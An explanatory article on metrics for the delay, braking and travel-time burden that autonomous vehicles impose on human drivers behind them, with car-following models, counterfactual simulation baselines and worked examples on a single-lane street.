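# Measuring how autonomous vehicles affect human drivers behind them: delay, deceleration and travel-time metrics

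## How one vehicle slows the vehicles behind it

In an autonomous vehicle, software controls the steering, acceleration and braking for part or all of a trip. On a street where overtaking is difficult, people driving behind such a vehicle can go no faster than it does. Besides crashes and completed trips, researchers therefore measure how much time these drivers lose, how much they have to brake, how long their trips take compared with a trip on an empty road, and how many vehicles a single slowdown affects.

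Suppose an autonomous car on a single-lane street slows for a pedestrian at a crossing, then speeds up again and delivers its passenger a few seconds late. The four people driving behind it have to slow as well, one after another. They may barely notice if the car eases off early, but if it brakes late and hard, they have to brake hard too. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2026) use much the same scene in *Ego2Flow*, a set of simulator tests for driving software. They point out that one pedestrian crossing can lead to quite different losses of speed along a line of vehicles, even when the lead vehicle gets through it safely.

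Most tests of driving software score only the vehicle at the front, recording whether it hit anything, broke a rule or failed to arrive. If the car brakes for the pedestrian in the same way with four drivers behind it as with an empty road behind it, it gets the same score, even though the four drivers braked and lost time. Connected Automated Driving's *Driving behaviour*, a European evaluation guide last revised in May 2025, also focuses on the vehicle under study and treats its effect on nearby road users as something an evaluation can include.

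A vehicle can avoid collisions and still burden the traffic around it. In *VehicleArena*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models drive cars through 112 simulated city tasks and measured the effect on surrounding traffic. GPT-5.6-Sol had no collisions but put the largest average burden on other vehicles of the seven models compared, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had four collisions and put the smallest. A safety score would not have revealed GPT-5.6-Sol's burden on other vehicles, although a progress score would have hinted at it, since the model averaged 11.4 km/h and usually failed to reach its destination before the deadline.

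Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an *externality*. Here it means an effect, good or bad, that a vehicle's driving has on people other than its users. In field experiments cited by Dong and colleagues, for example, one controlled vehicle benefited the traffic around it by damping stop-and-go waves. An autonomous vehicle's *driving policy* is the rule or trained model that determines how it steers, accelerates and brakes. A *follower* is any vehicle whose motion the autonomous vehicle ahead can constrain, directly or through the vehicles in between.

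### How a follower responds

To work out what a driving policy does to followers, one needs a description of how people drive behind another car. A *car-following model* is a formula that predicts a driver's speed from the motion of the vehicle ahead. The simplest one in wide use comes from the traffic theorist G. F. Newell. In Newell's model a follower repeats the path of the vehicle ahead, after a fixed time lag and a fixed distance further back, unless the road ahead is clear enough to drive at free-flow speed, the speed a driver would choose with no other traffic in the way. Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, writes it as a formula equivalent to this one:

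$$x_n(t+\tau) = \min\{\, x_n(t) + u\tau,\;\; x_{n-1}(t) - d \,\}$$

Here $x_n(t)$ is the position of vehicle $n$ at time $t$, vehicle $n-1$ is the one in front of it, $u$ is the free-flow speed, $\tau$ is the time lag and $d$ is the minimum spacing. Jin measures spacing from rear bumper to rear bumper, so $d$ includes the length of a car. The first term inside the brackets is where the follower would be after driving at free-flow speed for $\tau$ seconds. The second is the point a distance $d$ behind where the leader was $\tau$ seconds earlier. The follower's position is whichever of the two is further back. Jin derives the rule by assuming that drivers go as fast as they can without breaking the speed limit or letting the time gap to the vehicle in front fall below a minimum.

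When both vehicles hold a steady speed $v$ and the follower is as close as the model allows, the spacing is $d + v\tau$. With the typical values Jin gives, a lag $\tau$ of 1.6 s and a minimum spacing $d$ of 7 m, the spacing is 31 m at 15 m/s and 15 m at 5 m/s. Dividing the spacing by the speed gives the *time headway*, the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point, which is about 2.1 s at 15 m/s and 3 s at 5 m/s. Headway is longer at low speed because the 7 m takes longer to cover.

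The model is crude but has performed well. Ahn, Cassidy and Laval (2004), in *Verification of a simplified car-following theory*, measured vehicles leaving long queues at traffic signals and found that each one's path was essentially that of the vehicle ahead, shifted in time and space. The review *Car-Following Models* (2023) describes the model as often much more accurate than many more elaborate ones. However, the shifts differ from driver to driver, and modellers choose different typical values. For instance, *Ultra-fast Traffic Nowcasting and Control via Differentiable Agent-based Simulation* (2026) sets the time lag at 1 s. The basic model also puts no limit on braking, so a follower who catches up with a slower vehicle drops to its speed almost at once, which no real car can do. Jin discusses extensions that cap acceleration and deceleration for this reason.

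The main alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) devised in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce jams on German motorways. It predicts acceleration instead of position, by combining a tendency to accelerate with a tendency to brake. On a free road, the driver accelerates towards a desired speed, less strongly as that speed gets closer. The braking tendency depends on how the gap ahead compares with the driver's desired gap. The desired gap is a few metres at standstill, grows with speed to keep a chosen time headway, and grows further when the driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead. Two other parameters set the maximum acceleration and the comfortable deceleration. If a situation calls for more than comfortable braking, the simulated driver at first brakes harder than strictly necessary,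 to bring the situation back under control.

*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) attributes the popularity of the Intelligent Driver Model to its compact form, which can still represent free flow, congestion and stop-and-go waves. The model needs only the inputs that adaptive cruise control sensors supply, as the textbook chapter *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies* notes, so it can represent an automated vehicle as readily as a human driver. Its followers may soften a slowdown or make it worse, depending on the settings. In Newell's model, followers that are already close behind one another pass the slowdown on unchanged, which makes the arithmetic easy to check by hand.

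### Ways of holding others up

A vehicle can delay its followers simply by driving slowly. On a single lane, drivers who catch up with it must match its speed, and their delay grows with the distance they follow it. Each time the vehicle brakes, it delays its followers by a fixed amount of time and makes them brake too, which is uncomfortable. According to Yang and colleagues, merging, yielding and hesitating also change what surrounding vehicles can do.

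A large gap ahead of the autonomous vehicle is a less obvious cause of delay. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe kept a headway of more than 3 s while cruising behind another vehicle in all 120 runs. When the vehicle ahead pulled away from rest, Autoware began to move a median of 2.0 s later. This slow start hardly matters, since a Newell driver with a lag of 1.6 s would have started only 0.4 s sooner. The long headway matters more than the slow start, but only where vehicles queue, because on an open road a driver behind a large gap still travels at the speed of the traffic. Everyone behind the gap reaches a traffic light about a second later than they otherwise would, and if the light changes in that second, one of them waits through a whole red phase. If every vehicle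 in a lane kept a 3 s headway, the lane would carry 1,200 vehicles an hour, compared with roughly 1,740 at the 2.07 s headway that Newell's model gives for 15 m/s.

It is less clear whether autonomous vehicles in general leave such gaps. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that highly automated vehicles tend to keep longer headways and larger standstill spacings than human drivers, and counts this as a potential safety benefit. Lyu and colleagues fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to large sets of recorded trajectories and found that automated vehicles kept longer headways than human drivers at 10 m/s but shorter ones at 20 and 30 m/s. They warn that some of this reversal may reflect the road rather than the vehicle, because the high-speed recordings come partly from highways. Taken at face value, the result means that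 automated vehicles leave longer gaps in slow, crowded traffic, where such gaps are worst for the drivers behind them.

A lane change takes up space in the new lane and frees space in the old one, so it affects followers in both. Hou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the precise quantification of the impact*, used Japanese trajectory recordings to trace the effect of single lane changes that drivers chose to make. On average, a change affected five to six vehicles in each lane for about 24 s. Followers in the lane the vehicle entered lost ground, and followers in the lane it left gained some.

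An autonomous vehicle can also stop in the lane and stay there. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes at an intersection behind two driverless cars from the robotaxi company Waymo before she called the police. This is a single anecdote, but the problem is common enough that the US road safety regulator has become involved. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, describes federal pressure on developers whose vehicles obstruct emergency services. Such stops are hard to capture with metrics that assume the vehicles behind eventually finish their trips.

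### Three example policies

All the worked examples use the same street, which is 900 m long and has a single lane and a free-flow speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its *free-flow travel time*, the time a trip takes at a stated reference speed with no other traffic in the way, is therefore 60 s. The pedestrian crossing is 400 m from the start. Four drivers follow the autonomous vehicle according to Newell's model, with Jin's values of 1.6 s and 7 m.

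Under *gentle braking*, the autonomous vehicle slows from 15 to 5 m/s at 1 m/s², reaches 5 m/s at the crossing, then accelerates back to 15 m/s at the same rate. Under *sharp braking*, it slows between the same speeds at 4 m/s², so it starts braking much later. The two policies are identical from the crossing onwards. Under *slow cruising*, the vehicle holds 12 m/s throughout. It reaches the crossing about 33 s after entering the street, roughly 3 s later than under gentle braking and 6 s later than under sharp braking, and by then the pedestrian has gone.

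| Policy | Slowing down | Regaining speed | What the followers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 15 to 5 m/s at 1 m/s²: 10 s, 100 m | 5 to 15 m/s at 1 m/s²: 10 s, 100 m | Repeat the slowdown and the recovery |
| Sharp braking | 15 to 5 m/s at 4 m/s²: 2.5 s, 25 m | 5 to 15 m/s at 1 m/s²: 10 s, 100 m | Repeat the slowdown and the recovery |
| Slow cruising | None: 12 m/s for all 900 m | None | Brake at 1 m/s² for 3 s just before the street begins, then hold 12 m/s |

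Jin gives 1.67 m/s² as a comfortable deceleration and about 9 m/s² for an emergency stop on a dry road. Gentle braking is well below the comfortable rate. Sharp braking is more than twice that rate but far below that of an emergency stop.

In the two braking examples, the followers enter the street at 15 m/s with 31 m between vehicles, the closest spacing the model permits at that speed. Each follower therefore repeats the autonomous vehicle's slowdown in full, 1.6 s later and 7 m further back than the vehicle ahead. The fourth follower starts braking 6.4 s after the autonomous vehicle and 28 m further back. A driver who started 60 m behind would have room to absorb part of the slowdown and would lose less time, so these examples are more representative of dense traffic.

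In the slow-cruising case, the followers arrive at 15 m/s and catch up with a vehicle travelling at 12 m/s. The basic model would have them slow down almost instantly, so the example assumes they brake over a plausible 3 s instead. It also assumes they finish braking before the street begins, so that all four cover the whole 900 m at 12 m/s.

### Three choices behind every metric

Measuring this effect requires deciding which vehicles to count. The examples include four followers and leave out a fifth that might arrive a minute later. Yang and colleagues count all other vehicles that have a trip to complete. Dong and colleagues also include vehicles still waiting to enter a road network that is too full to admit them.

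A second choice is the baseline for the followers, such as how they would drive on an empty road or on the same street behind another driver. This choice can change the size of the measured effect and even whether it is a harm or a benefit.

The last choice is when to stop counting. Hou and colleagues criticise earlier work that assumed in advance that a lane change affects five followers for 9 s each. In their own data the effect lasted more than twice as long. For a driver stuck behind a stopped vehicle until the test ends, the measured delay depends almost entirely on the stopping rule. Dong and colleagues count the delay of an unfinished trip until the observation window ends. Yang and colleagues compute trip delay only for vehicles that arrive in both the test and the comparison run, so they leave the stuck driver out of that figure and count the effect under queueing time and missed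 arrivals instead. The starting point matters as well, because an observer who starts recording at the entrance to the example street will see four followers driving at a steady 12 m/s behind the slow cruiser, and no braking.

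## What the followers' trips are compared with

When the autonomous vehicle brakes gently, each follower takes 20 s to cover a stretch of street that would take 13.3 s on an empty road at 15 m/s, a delay of 6.7 s. The autonomous vehicle isn't responsible for all of that delay, because a human driver would also have slowed for the crossing pedestrian. If a human driver would have delayed each follower by 4 s, gentle braking adds 2.7 s. If a more cautious driver would have delayed them by 8 s, gentle braking saves each follower 1.3 s.

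All three figures describe the same trips, measured against different baselines. Four baselines are in use.

| Baseline | Question | Cost of gentle braking to each follower |
|---|---|---|
| Free flow | How much longer did the trip take than on an empty road? | 6.7 s |
| Vehicle removed | How much time did the vehicle's presence cost? | 2.7 s if the next driver has to slow for the pedestrian instead, 6.7 s if the pedestrian has gone |
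| Reference driver | How much more did this driving policy cost than another driver in the same place? | 2.7 s |
| Before and after | How have trips changed since autonomous vehicles arrived? | No figure for a single vehicle |

Free flow is the easiest baseline to apply. It requires only a distance and a reference speed, and it works on real roads as well as in simulation. But the result combines the delay from everything that slowed the follower, including pedestrians, red lights and other traffic, so the same driving policy will look worse on a busy street than on a quiet one.

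If the autonomous vehicle is removed, the pedestrian is still there, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the vehicle's effect. The first follower reaches the crossing about 2 s later than the autonomous vehicle would have. Unless the pedestrian has gone by then, that driver has to slow down, and so does everyone behind. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that this driver would lose the same 4 s and delay the others by 4 s. Any car also takes up road space. In a queue leaving a traffic light, each car delays those behind it by roughly 2 s however well it is driven, so even a flawless vehicle causes a delay when measured against this baseline. That delay is useful for setting a road toll, but less useful for judging a driving policy, since a human driver would have taken up the same space.

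A reference driver in the same place gives the fairest test of a policy, provided that both drivers face the same situation. The slow cruiser never met the pedestrian because it reached the crossing late. The comparison should therefore fix the moment when the pedestrian steps out and let each driver reach the crossing at its own time, whether or not it meets the pedestrian. The result also depends on the choice of reference driver, as the 4 s and 8 s drivers show. The reference might be an average person, a careful one or a simulator's standard driver, and a study's result is incomplete unless the study says which it used.

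### Running the same traffic twice

Nobody can rerun a real morning with a different driver in one of the cars. A simulator can, and the rerun with the autonomous vehicle removed or driven by another policy is called a *counterfactual run*. The procedure goes like this:

1. Fix the street, the traffic lights, and every other road user's starting time and route. Fix the *random seed* as well, which is the number from which the simulator generates its random choices.
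2. Run the traffic with the policy under test and record when each vehicle finishes its trip.
3. Reset everything and run it again with the same seed, changing only the autonomous vehicle.
4. Match each vehicle with itself in the other run and subtract the two times.
5. Repeat with other seeds and average the results.

In the example, each of the four followers takes 66.7 s in the first run and 64 s behind the reference driver. The difference is 2.7 s per follower, or 10.7 *vehicle-seconds* (the unit for delay summed over vehicles) in total.

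Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, use the version in which the vehicle disappears. They define the marginal cost of autonomous vehicle $i$ as

$$m_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left( e_j - e_j^{(-i)} \right)$$

where $e_j$ is the travel time of vehicle $j$ in the full simulation and $e_j^{(-i)}$ is its travel time when vehicle $i$ is missing and everyone else keeps the same route and departure time. Time that one driver gains cancels time that another loses. The method is expensive, because every autonomous vehicle needs a run of its own. With about 414 autonomous vehicles and 10,000 simulated days of training, that comes to some 4.1 million extra runs.

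Researchers can apply the same reasoning to real recordings by simulating the alternative. Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, took 3,396 recorded scenes in which one car followed another while a third drove independently. They used simulated alternatives to determine whether one driver's decision had caused another's, and were more accurate than methods that look only for patterns in the recorded data. Their method identifies who affected whom but does not measure the resulting delay.

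The shared seed in step 3 matters because simulated drivers vary at random. If $X$ and $Y$ are the total travel times in the two runs, the variance of the difference between them is

$$\mathrm{var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{var}(X) + \mathrm{var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(X,Y)$$

The last term is large when chance affects the two runs in much the same way. Suppose that each total has a standard deviation of 20 vehicle-seconds, nearly twice the 10.7 vehicle-seconds that the researcher hopes to detect. With unrelated seeds, the difference has a standard deviation of 28, and reducing the standard error to 2 takes 200 pairs of runs. If the runs have a correlation of 0.9, 20 pairs are enough. Traffic researchers have long known that common random numbers can reduce the number of runs needed. Rathi (1992) discussed the method for road network simulations in *The use of common random numbers to reduce the variance*,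 and the 2023 article *On the use of common random numbers in activity-based travel demand modeling* found that it can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to compare travel scenarios.

### Why the two runs drift apart

Two simulation runs with the same seed can still differ in their drivers' random behaviour if the inputs differ. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that several of these studies use, gives identical results when run twice with the same inputs. However, its standard drivers vary their speed at random, and according to the *Randomness* page of its documentation, these variations come from a fixed sequence of random numbers. The simulator keeps separate sequences for loading vehicles and for driving them, so that adding a vehicle later does not disturb those already on the road.

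Many vehicles, though, draw their random numbers from the same driving sequence. A reply on SUMO's mailing list, under the heading *Question regarding the influence of the ccoolness-Parameter on SUMO (using EIDM)*, describes how this affects one of SUMO's car-following models. A vehicle draws a different number of random values depending on whether it intends to drive faster or slower than 3 m/s. If it draws one more value than it did in the other run, every later value in the sequence is used for a different purpose. A car that never came near the autonomous vehicle may then drive differently, and step 4 will count the change as an effect of the policy.

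Epidemiologists have the same problem with simulated epidemics, where a purely beneficial vaccine can appear to make a disease worse. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, solved it by giving each simulated person's decision at each moment its own random number, which stays the same in both runs whatever anyone else does. For some applications, this cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold. A traffic simulator could assign random numbers to drivers' decisions in the same way.

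Even with perfectly matched random numbers, the runs would eventually diverge, because traffic can magnify a small difference. A follower who arrives at a light 2.7 s late may find it red and wait another 40 s. PTV Group, which makes the traffic simulator Vissim, gives the example of a junction near capacity where one fewer car gets through on each green light. The leftover cars form a queue that grows for the rest of the simulation. In *Experiences with iterated traffic microsimulations in Dallas*, a 1997 account of city-wide simulations, changing only the random seed produced dramatically different traffic at 9:30 in the morning.

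This second kind of drift is a real effect. If the autonomous vehicle made someone miss the light, its driving caused the 40 s delay in that run. But a slightly different signal timing would have avoided the delay, so a single pair of runs is weak evidence about the policy. Averaging over many seeds and signal timings helps, as does ending the run soon after the slowdown has passed, although a short run misses queues that develop later. The Dallas study adds that even an average can mislead when the outcomes fall into two groups, such as followers who catch the light and followers who miss it.

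### Nine language models in the same driving seat

VehicleArena, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the reference-driver baseline to other people's delays in the most detail. They tested nine language models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, MIMO-V2.6-Pro, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3-Flash, GPT-5.6-Sol, and four versions of Qwen (3.8-Max, 3.8-27B, 3-VL-8B and 3-VL-32B). In 80 of the 112 tasks, the tested model drove one car and SUMO controlled all the other vehicles, 13 on average. In the other 32, Qwen3.8-27B drove three more cars. Each tested model attempted every task three times.

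Before testing the models, the researchers ran every task with SUMO's own driver in the test car. Each run provided a baseline and a deadline. The deadline was normally 10 s after the last SUMO-controlled vehicle arrived or the last scheduled event happened, whichever was later. Only the driver of the test car changed between the baseline and the test. The three Qwen drivers kept the same instructions and passengers but could react to the test car's actions.

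In the formulas, $i$ stands for one surrounding vehicle in one task. For the run with the model, $a_i$ is its arrival time, $q_i$ is the time it spends queueing, $c_i$ is 1 if it was in any collision and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is 1 if it arrived and 0 otherwise. A prime marks the same quantity in the run with SUMO's driver. The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero if it is not. With $K$ tasks, the two measures of delay, in vehicle-seconds per task, are

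$$D_{\text{arr}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in B} \left[a_i - a_i'\right]_+ \qquad D_{\text{queue}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i} \left[q_i - q_i'\right]_+$$

where $B$ contains only the vehicles that arrived in both runs, while the queueing sum covers all of them. The changes in collisions and in failures to arrive, in percentage points, are

$$\Delta C = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i} \left(c_i - c_i'\right) \qquad \Delta N = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i} \left(r_i' - r_i\right)$$

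with $N$ the total number of surrounding vehicles over all the tasks.

The delay formulas count late arrivals and ignore early ones. If one driver arrives 5 s late and another 5 s early, $D_{\text{arr}}$ is 5 vehicle-seconds, whereas the sum that Psarou and colleagues use would be zero. This is reasonable, since one driver's gain does not make up for another's delay, but it means that random drift no longer averages out. If drift alone shifted the arrival times of 13 vehicles by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2 s, $D_{\text{arr}}$ would come to about 10 vehicle-seconds per task for a policy that had no effect. Short tasks limit this problem, and the deadlines averaged 90 s with one language model on the road and 50 s with four. With four, however, SUMO's seed does not control all of the drift, because language models can give different answers to the same input.

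Yang and colleagues report the effect on other vehicles for seven of the nine models. When only the test car used a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol imposed the largest burden, mainly through delays and missed arrivals, and Qwen3.8-27B the smallest. With four such cars, Qwen3.8-27B was the worst, causing long queues and the largest increase in collisions among surrounding vehicles. Qwen3.8-Max did best, with the fewest extra failures to arrive and fewer collisions around it than with SUMO's driver. But with every model, fewer surrounding vehicles arrived on time in these 32 tasks than with SUMO's driver.

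The overall ranking, with GPT-5.6-Sol worst and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash best, depends on the weights given to arrival delay, queueing, collisions and missed arrivals. Yang and colleagues put these four measures on a common scale and averaged them for a chart, but they offer the average only as a visual summary. A measure scores 100 for 45 vehicle-seconds of arrival delay, 60 vehicle-seconds of queueing or an extra 1.25 percentage points of vehicles in collisions. An extra percentage point of vehicles failing to arrive scores 1, so a one-point rise in the collision rate counts as much as an 80-point rise in the failure rate. Giving missed trips more weight could change the order.

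Two features of the set-up also make the models look worse than their driving alone would. SUMO's driver belongs to the same simulator as the surrounding traffic, so scoring below it does not show that a model drives worse than a person. The language models had simulated passengers, who sometimes asked them to slow down in fog or near the destination. Without the passenger, Kimi-K3 completed 21 tasks that it had failed with one. In nine of those failures, it had run out of time after complying with the passenger's request for a low speed. Passengers' requests therefore probably caused some of the delay behind these cars.

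### Recorded traffic cannot be held up

Many tests of driving software use recordings from real streets instead of simulated drivers. In *log replay*, the autonomous vehicle takes the place of the car that made the recording, and every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements regardless of what the autonomous vehicle does. This produces realistic traffic with little effort, but it cannot measure harm to followers, because a replayed follower brakes and arrives exactly as it did in the recording, so its added delay is always zero.

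Instead, the cars crash. Suppose the four followers in the example come from a recording in which everyone drove at 15 m/s, and the cars are 5 m long. The autonomous vehicle starts to brake for the pedestrian at a gentle 1 m/s². The first follower, 26 m behind its bumper, keeps to its recorded speed of 15 m/s and hits it about 7 s later, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often such crashes happen. Their test system turns recorded drives into 3D scenes in which driving software can choose its own path. They ran four driving programs through 55 scenes, up to three times each, both with replayed traffic and with traffic that reacts. Under replay, 39 to 47% of the episodes ended in a collision, and most of these were not the software's fault. Of those not-at-fault collisions, 98% were rear-end collisions. Only 6% followed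 braking harder than 4 m/s², so abrupt stops were not the main cause. In the case they illustrate, the software drove more slowly than the car in the recording.

In the reactive version, each recorded vehicle follows its original path and speed until something blocks the way, then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model. Compared with replay, the number of episodes with a collision that was not the software's fault fell from 195 to 9 out of 656. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10, so the rise may be chance. An evaluator relying on the replay results would have either blamed the software for crashes caused by the test method or discarded those episodes and lost the cases in which the software delayed human drivers.

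Reactive traffic of this kind is still poorly suited to measuring delay, which AETHER was not built to do. Once the way is clear, a recorded vehicle that has fallen behind drives up to 3 m/s faster than it did in the recording until it is back on schedule. A follower that lost 6.7 s at 15 m/s is 100 m behind and would make up most of that distance in a little over half a minute. The episodes last at most 12 s, which is too short for a full recovery but also too short to capture gentle braking, which takes 20 s. The system also adds vehicles when traffic near the autonomous vehicle thins out, so two policies may not encounter the same traffic. None of the vehicles change lanes, and Li and colleagues have not tested whether the vehicles react as real drivers do.

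A simulator that learns from recordings can also produce followers that react unrealistically. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) examined TrafficBots V1.5, a model trained to predict how all the vehicles in a scene will move. In one scene, it predicted that the recording car would drive straight through a junction. When the researchers made that car stop at the yellow light, as it had in reality, the simulated car behind ran into it. They found that taking control of one car made the simulation noticeably less realistic in about a quarter of 4,393 scenes. A model that normally moves every vehicle can avoid conflicts by coordinating their movements, and it may never have learned to respond to a car it does not control. Before using any simulator to measure delay, one should at least check that the followers slow down when the car ahead does.

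### Before and after autonomous vehicles arrive

The routing study by Psarou and colleagues, from October 2026, also uses a before-and-after baseline. They simulated traffic on the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins in France, with 523. For the first 300 simulated days, all the drivers were human and gradually settled on their preferred routes. The researchers then replaced some of them with autonomous vehicles that had the same departure times, origins and destinations but learned for themselves which of four routes to take. The autonomous vehicles learned for 10,000 days, and the researchers then measured the results over 100 days.

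When 40% of the vehicles in Ingolstadt were autonomous and each optimized only its own travel time, human drivers' trips took 1.7% longer than before, or about 10 s on a ten-minute trip. The autonomous vehicles' trips took 3.7% less time, and the average travel time over all vehicles fell by 0.5%. Looking only at the overall average would miss the delay to human drivers.

Psarou and colleagues then gave the autonomous vehicles a small penalty for the delay they caused others, calculated by the removal method described above. The human drivers' loss shrank to 1.1%, and the autonomous vehicles did no worse than before. A heavier penalty helped the human drivers further but lengthened the autonomous vehicles' trips and eventually the average trip as well.

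All of these effects come from route choice. An autonomous vehicle that takes a short cut can delay people at a junction it left minutes earlier, even if none of them drove behind it. The 1.7% therefore does not measure the effects of braking, gaps or hesitation, and one cannot add it to the 2.7 s from the pedestrian crossing. The figure may also be specific to the set-up, because the simulated people stopped adapting once the autonomous vehicles arrived, whereas real drivers would try another road if their usual one became busier.

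The simulated cities at least held everything else constant. On real streets, roadworks, new housing and changes in working habits also affect travel times, and over a few years their effects could easily exceed a change of 1.7%. A before-and-after study of real traffic would need a similar district without autonomous vehicles, so that researchers could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway.

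## Added delay in seconds

A follower's *added delay* is its travel time minus its travel time in the baseline. If follower $j$ takes $T_j$ seconds and would have taken $T_j^0$ seconds in the baseline, its delay $d_j$, the total $D$ for $N$ vehicles and the mean per vehicle $\bar d$ are

$$d_j = T_j - T_j^0 \qquad D = \sum_{j=1}^{N} d_j \qquad \bar d = \frac{D}{N}$$

Compared with free flow at 15 m/s, the four drivers behind the gently braking vehicle lose 6.7 s each, or 26.7 vehicle-seconds in total. With ten drivers equally close behind, the mean would still be 6.7 s but the total would be 66.7 vehicle-seconds. If the original four are averaged with 96 vehicles that were never near the pedestrian crossing, the total stays at 26.7 vehicle-seconds but the mean falls to 0.27 s. Totals are therefore comparable only between runs with the same traffic, and means only if they cover the same set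 of vehicles.

### From speed to lost time

A simulator records every vehicle's speed from moment to moment, and the delay follows from those speeds. At 15 m/s, a follower covers 15 m in a second. At 5 m/s it covers a third of that, so it loses two-thirds of a second for every second it drives. A stationary follower loses the whole second. Adding up these losses over a trip of length $L$ that takes $T$ seconds, with speed $v(t)$ and reference speed $u$, gives the *time-loss integral*:

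$$\int_0^T \left(1 - \frac{v(t)}{u}\right) dt \;=\; T - \frac{1}{u}\int_0^T v(t)\,dt \;=\; T - \frac{L}{u}$$

The second step works because the integral of speed over time is distance. $L/u$ is the free-flow travel time, so the result is the added delay. This delay also equals $(uT - L)/u$, where $uT$ is the distance the follower would have covered in $T$ seconds at the reference speed and $L$ is the distance it covered. The delay is therefore the lost distance divided by the reference speed. If the reference speed changes along the route, the integral still gives the right answer, but there is no single speed by which to divide the lost distance.

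The delay from gentle braking is easy to check by hand. The follower's shortfall from the reference speed grows by 1 m/s each second until it reaches 10 m/s, then shrinks at the same rate. Adding up the shortfall for each second gives a loss of 100 m, which takes 6.7 s to cover at 15 m/s. Under sharp braking the shortfall also peaks at 10 m/s but lasts 12.5 s instead of 20 s. Under slow cruising it is 3 m/s for 75 s.

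| Policy | Lost distance per follower | Added delay per follower | Total for four followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 100 m | 6.7 s | 26.7 vehicle-seconds |
| Sharp braking | 62.5 m | 4.2 s | 16.7 vehicle-seconds |
| Slow cruising | 225 m | 15 s | 60 vehicle-seconds |

For any slowdown from the reference speed by $\Delta v$, with deceleration $b$ and acceleration $a$, the delay is

$$d = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2u}\left(\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

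Because the drop in speed is squared, a vehicle that slowed gently to 10 m/s instead of 5 m/s would delay each follower by only 1.7 s. The two terms in brackets separate the recovery from the braking. The recovery adds 3.3 s under both braking policies, and the braking adds 3.3 s when gentle and 0.8 s when sharp. Following the slow cruiser adds 1 s for every 60 m, so 400 m behind it adds as much delay as one gentle slowdown to 5 m/s.

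The totals also assume closely packed traffic. If each driver had started 60 m behind the vehicle ahead instead of 31 m, the four followers would lose 71 m, 42 m, 13 m and nothing, and gentle braking would cause 8.4 vehicle-seconds of delay instead of 26.7.

### The reference speed and the cap

The European project CoEXist, which helped cities prepare for automated vehicles, adopted almost the same calculation. In *Definitions of performance metrics and qualitative indicators*, Olstam, Johansson and colleagues (2019) add up the losses over short time steps, so they don't have to simulate every road user a second time on an empty network. However, their reference speed is each road user's desired speed. Suppose that a driver who wants to drive at 18 m/s follows an autonomous vehicle that keeps to the speed limit of 15 m/s. Over 900 m, the driver loses 10 s relative to the desired speed but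 no time relative to the speed limit. Olstam and colleagues expect automated vehicles to obey limits that human drivers routinely break, so this case will be common. The choice of reference speed therefore implicitly makes a value judgement about whether preventing someone from speeding should count as delay.

Speeding after the slowdown also affects the measured delay. A follower who loses 6.7 s and then drives the last 400 m at 18 m/s gains back 4.4 s and arrives 2.2 s late. The plain integral subtracts this gain from the loss. Dong and colleagues prevent this by capping the ratio of actual to reference speed at 1, which leaves the delay at 6.7 s. The driver regained the time by breaking the speed limit, and it would be odd to credit the autonomous vehicle for that.

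The capped integral gives a delay of 2 s for a driver who spends half of a 60 s trip at 16 m/s and half at 14 m/s, even though that driver arrives on time. Most drivers' speed varies, so a capped measure will show some delay on almost any trip. An evaluator should therefore apply the same cap to the baseline run and subtract that run's delay.

Neither version of the integral includes the delay caused by a detour. A driver who turns off to escape a blocked street and drives an extra 900 m at 15 m/s arrives a minute late, but the integral is zero because the driver never went below the reference speed. Olstam and colleagues assume fixed routes for their calculation. Where drivers can leave the street, comparing arrival times is more reliable.

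### Trips that have not finished

Suppose a test allows each follower 70 s from the moment it enters the street. Followers of the sharply braking vehicle finish in 64.2 s, and followers of the gently braking one finish in 66.7 s. Followers of the slow cruiser need 75 s, so none of them finish. If the evaluator averages only completed trips, the slow cruiser will have no recorded delay, even though it delays its followers the most.

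The time-loss integral avoids this problem because it can be calculated at any point in a trip. After 70 s behind the slow cruiser, a follower has covered 840 m, which would have taken 56 s at the reference speed, so it has lost 14 s. This is a lower bound on the total delay, which continues to grow after the test ends.

Dong and colleagues use the integral in this way for unfinished trips. Each planned trip $r$ has a release time $a_r$, when the vehicle is due to set off, and a completion time $c_r$, which is infinite if the vehicle never completes it. With $\alpha_r(t)$ for the capped speed ratio, $T$ for the end of the observation window and $R$ for the number of trips, the mean delay is

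$$\bar d = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}\int_{a_r}^{\min(c_r,\,T)} \bigl(1-\alpha_r(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

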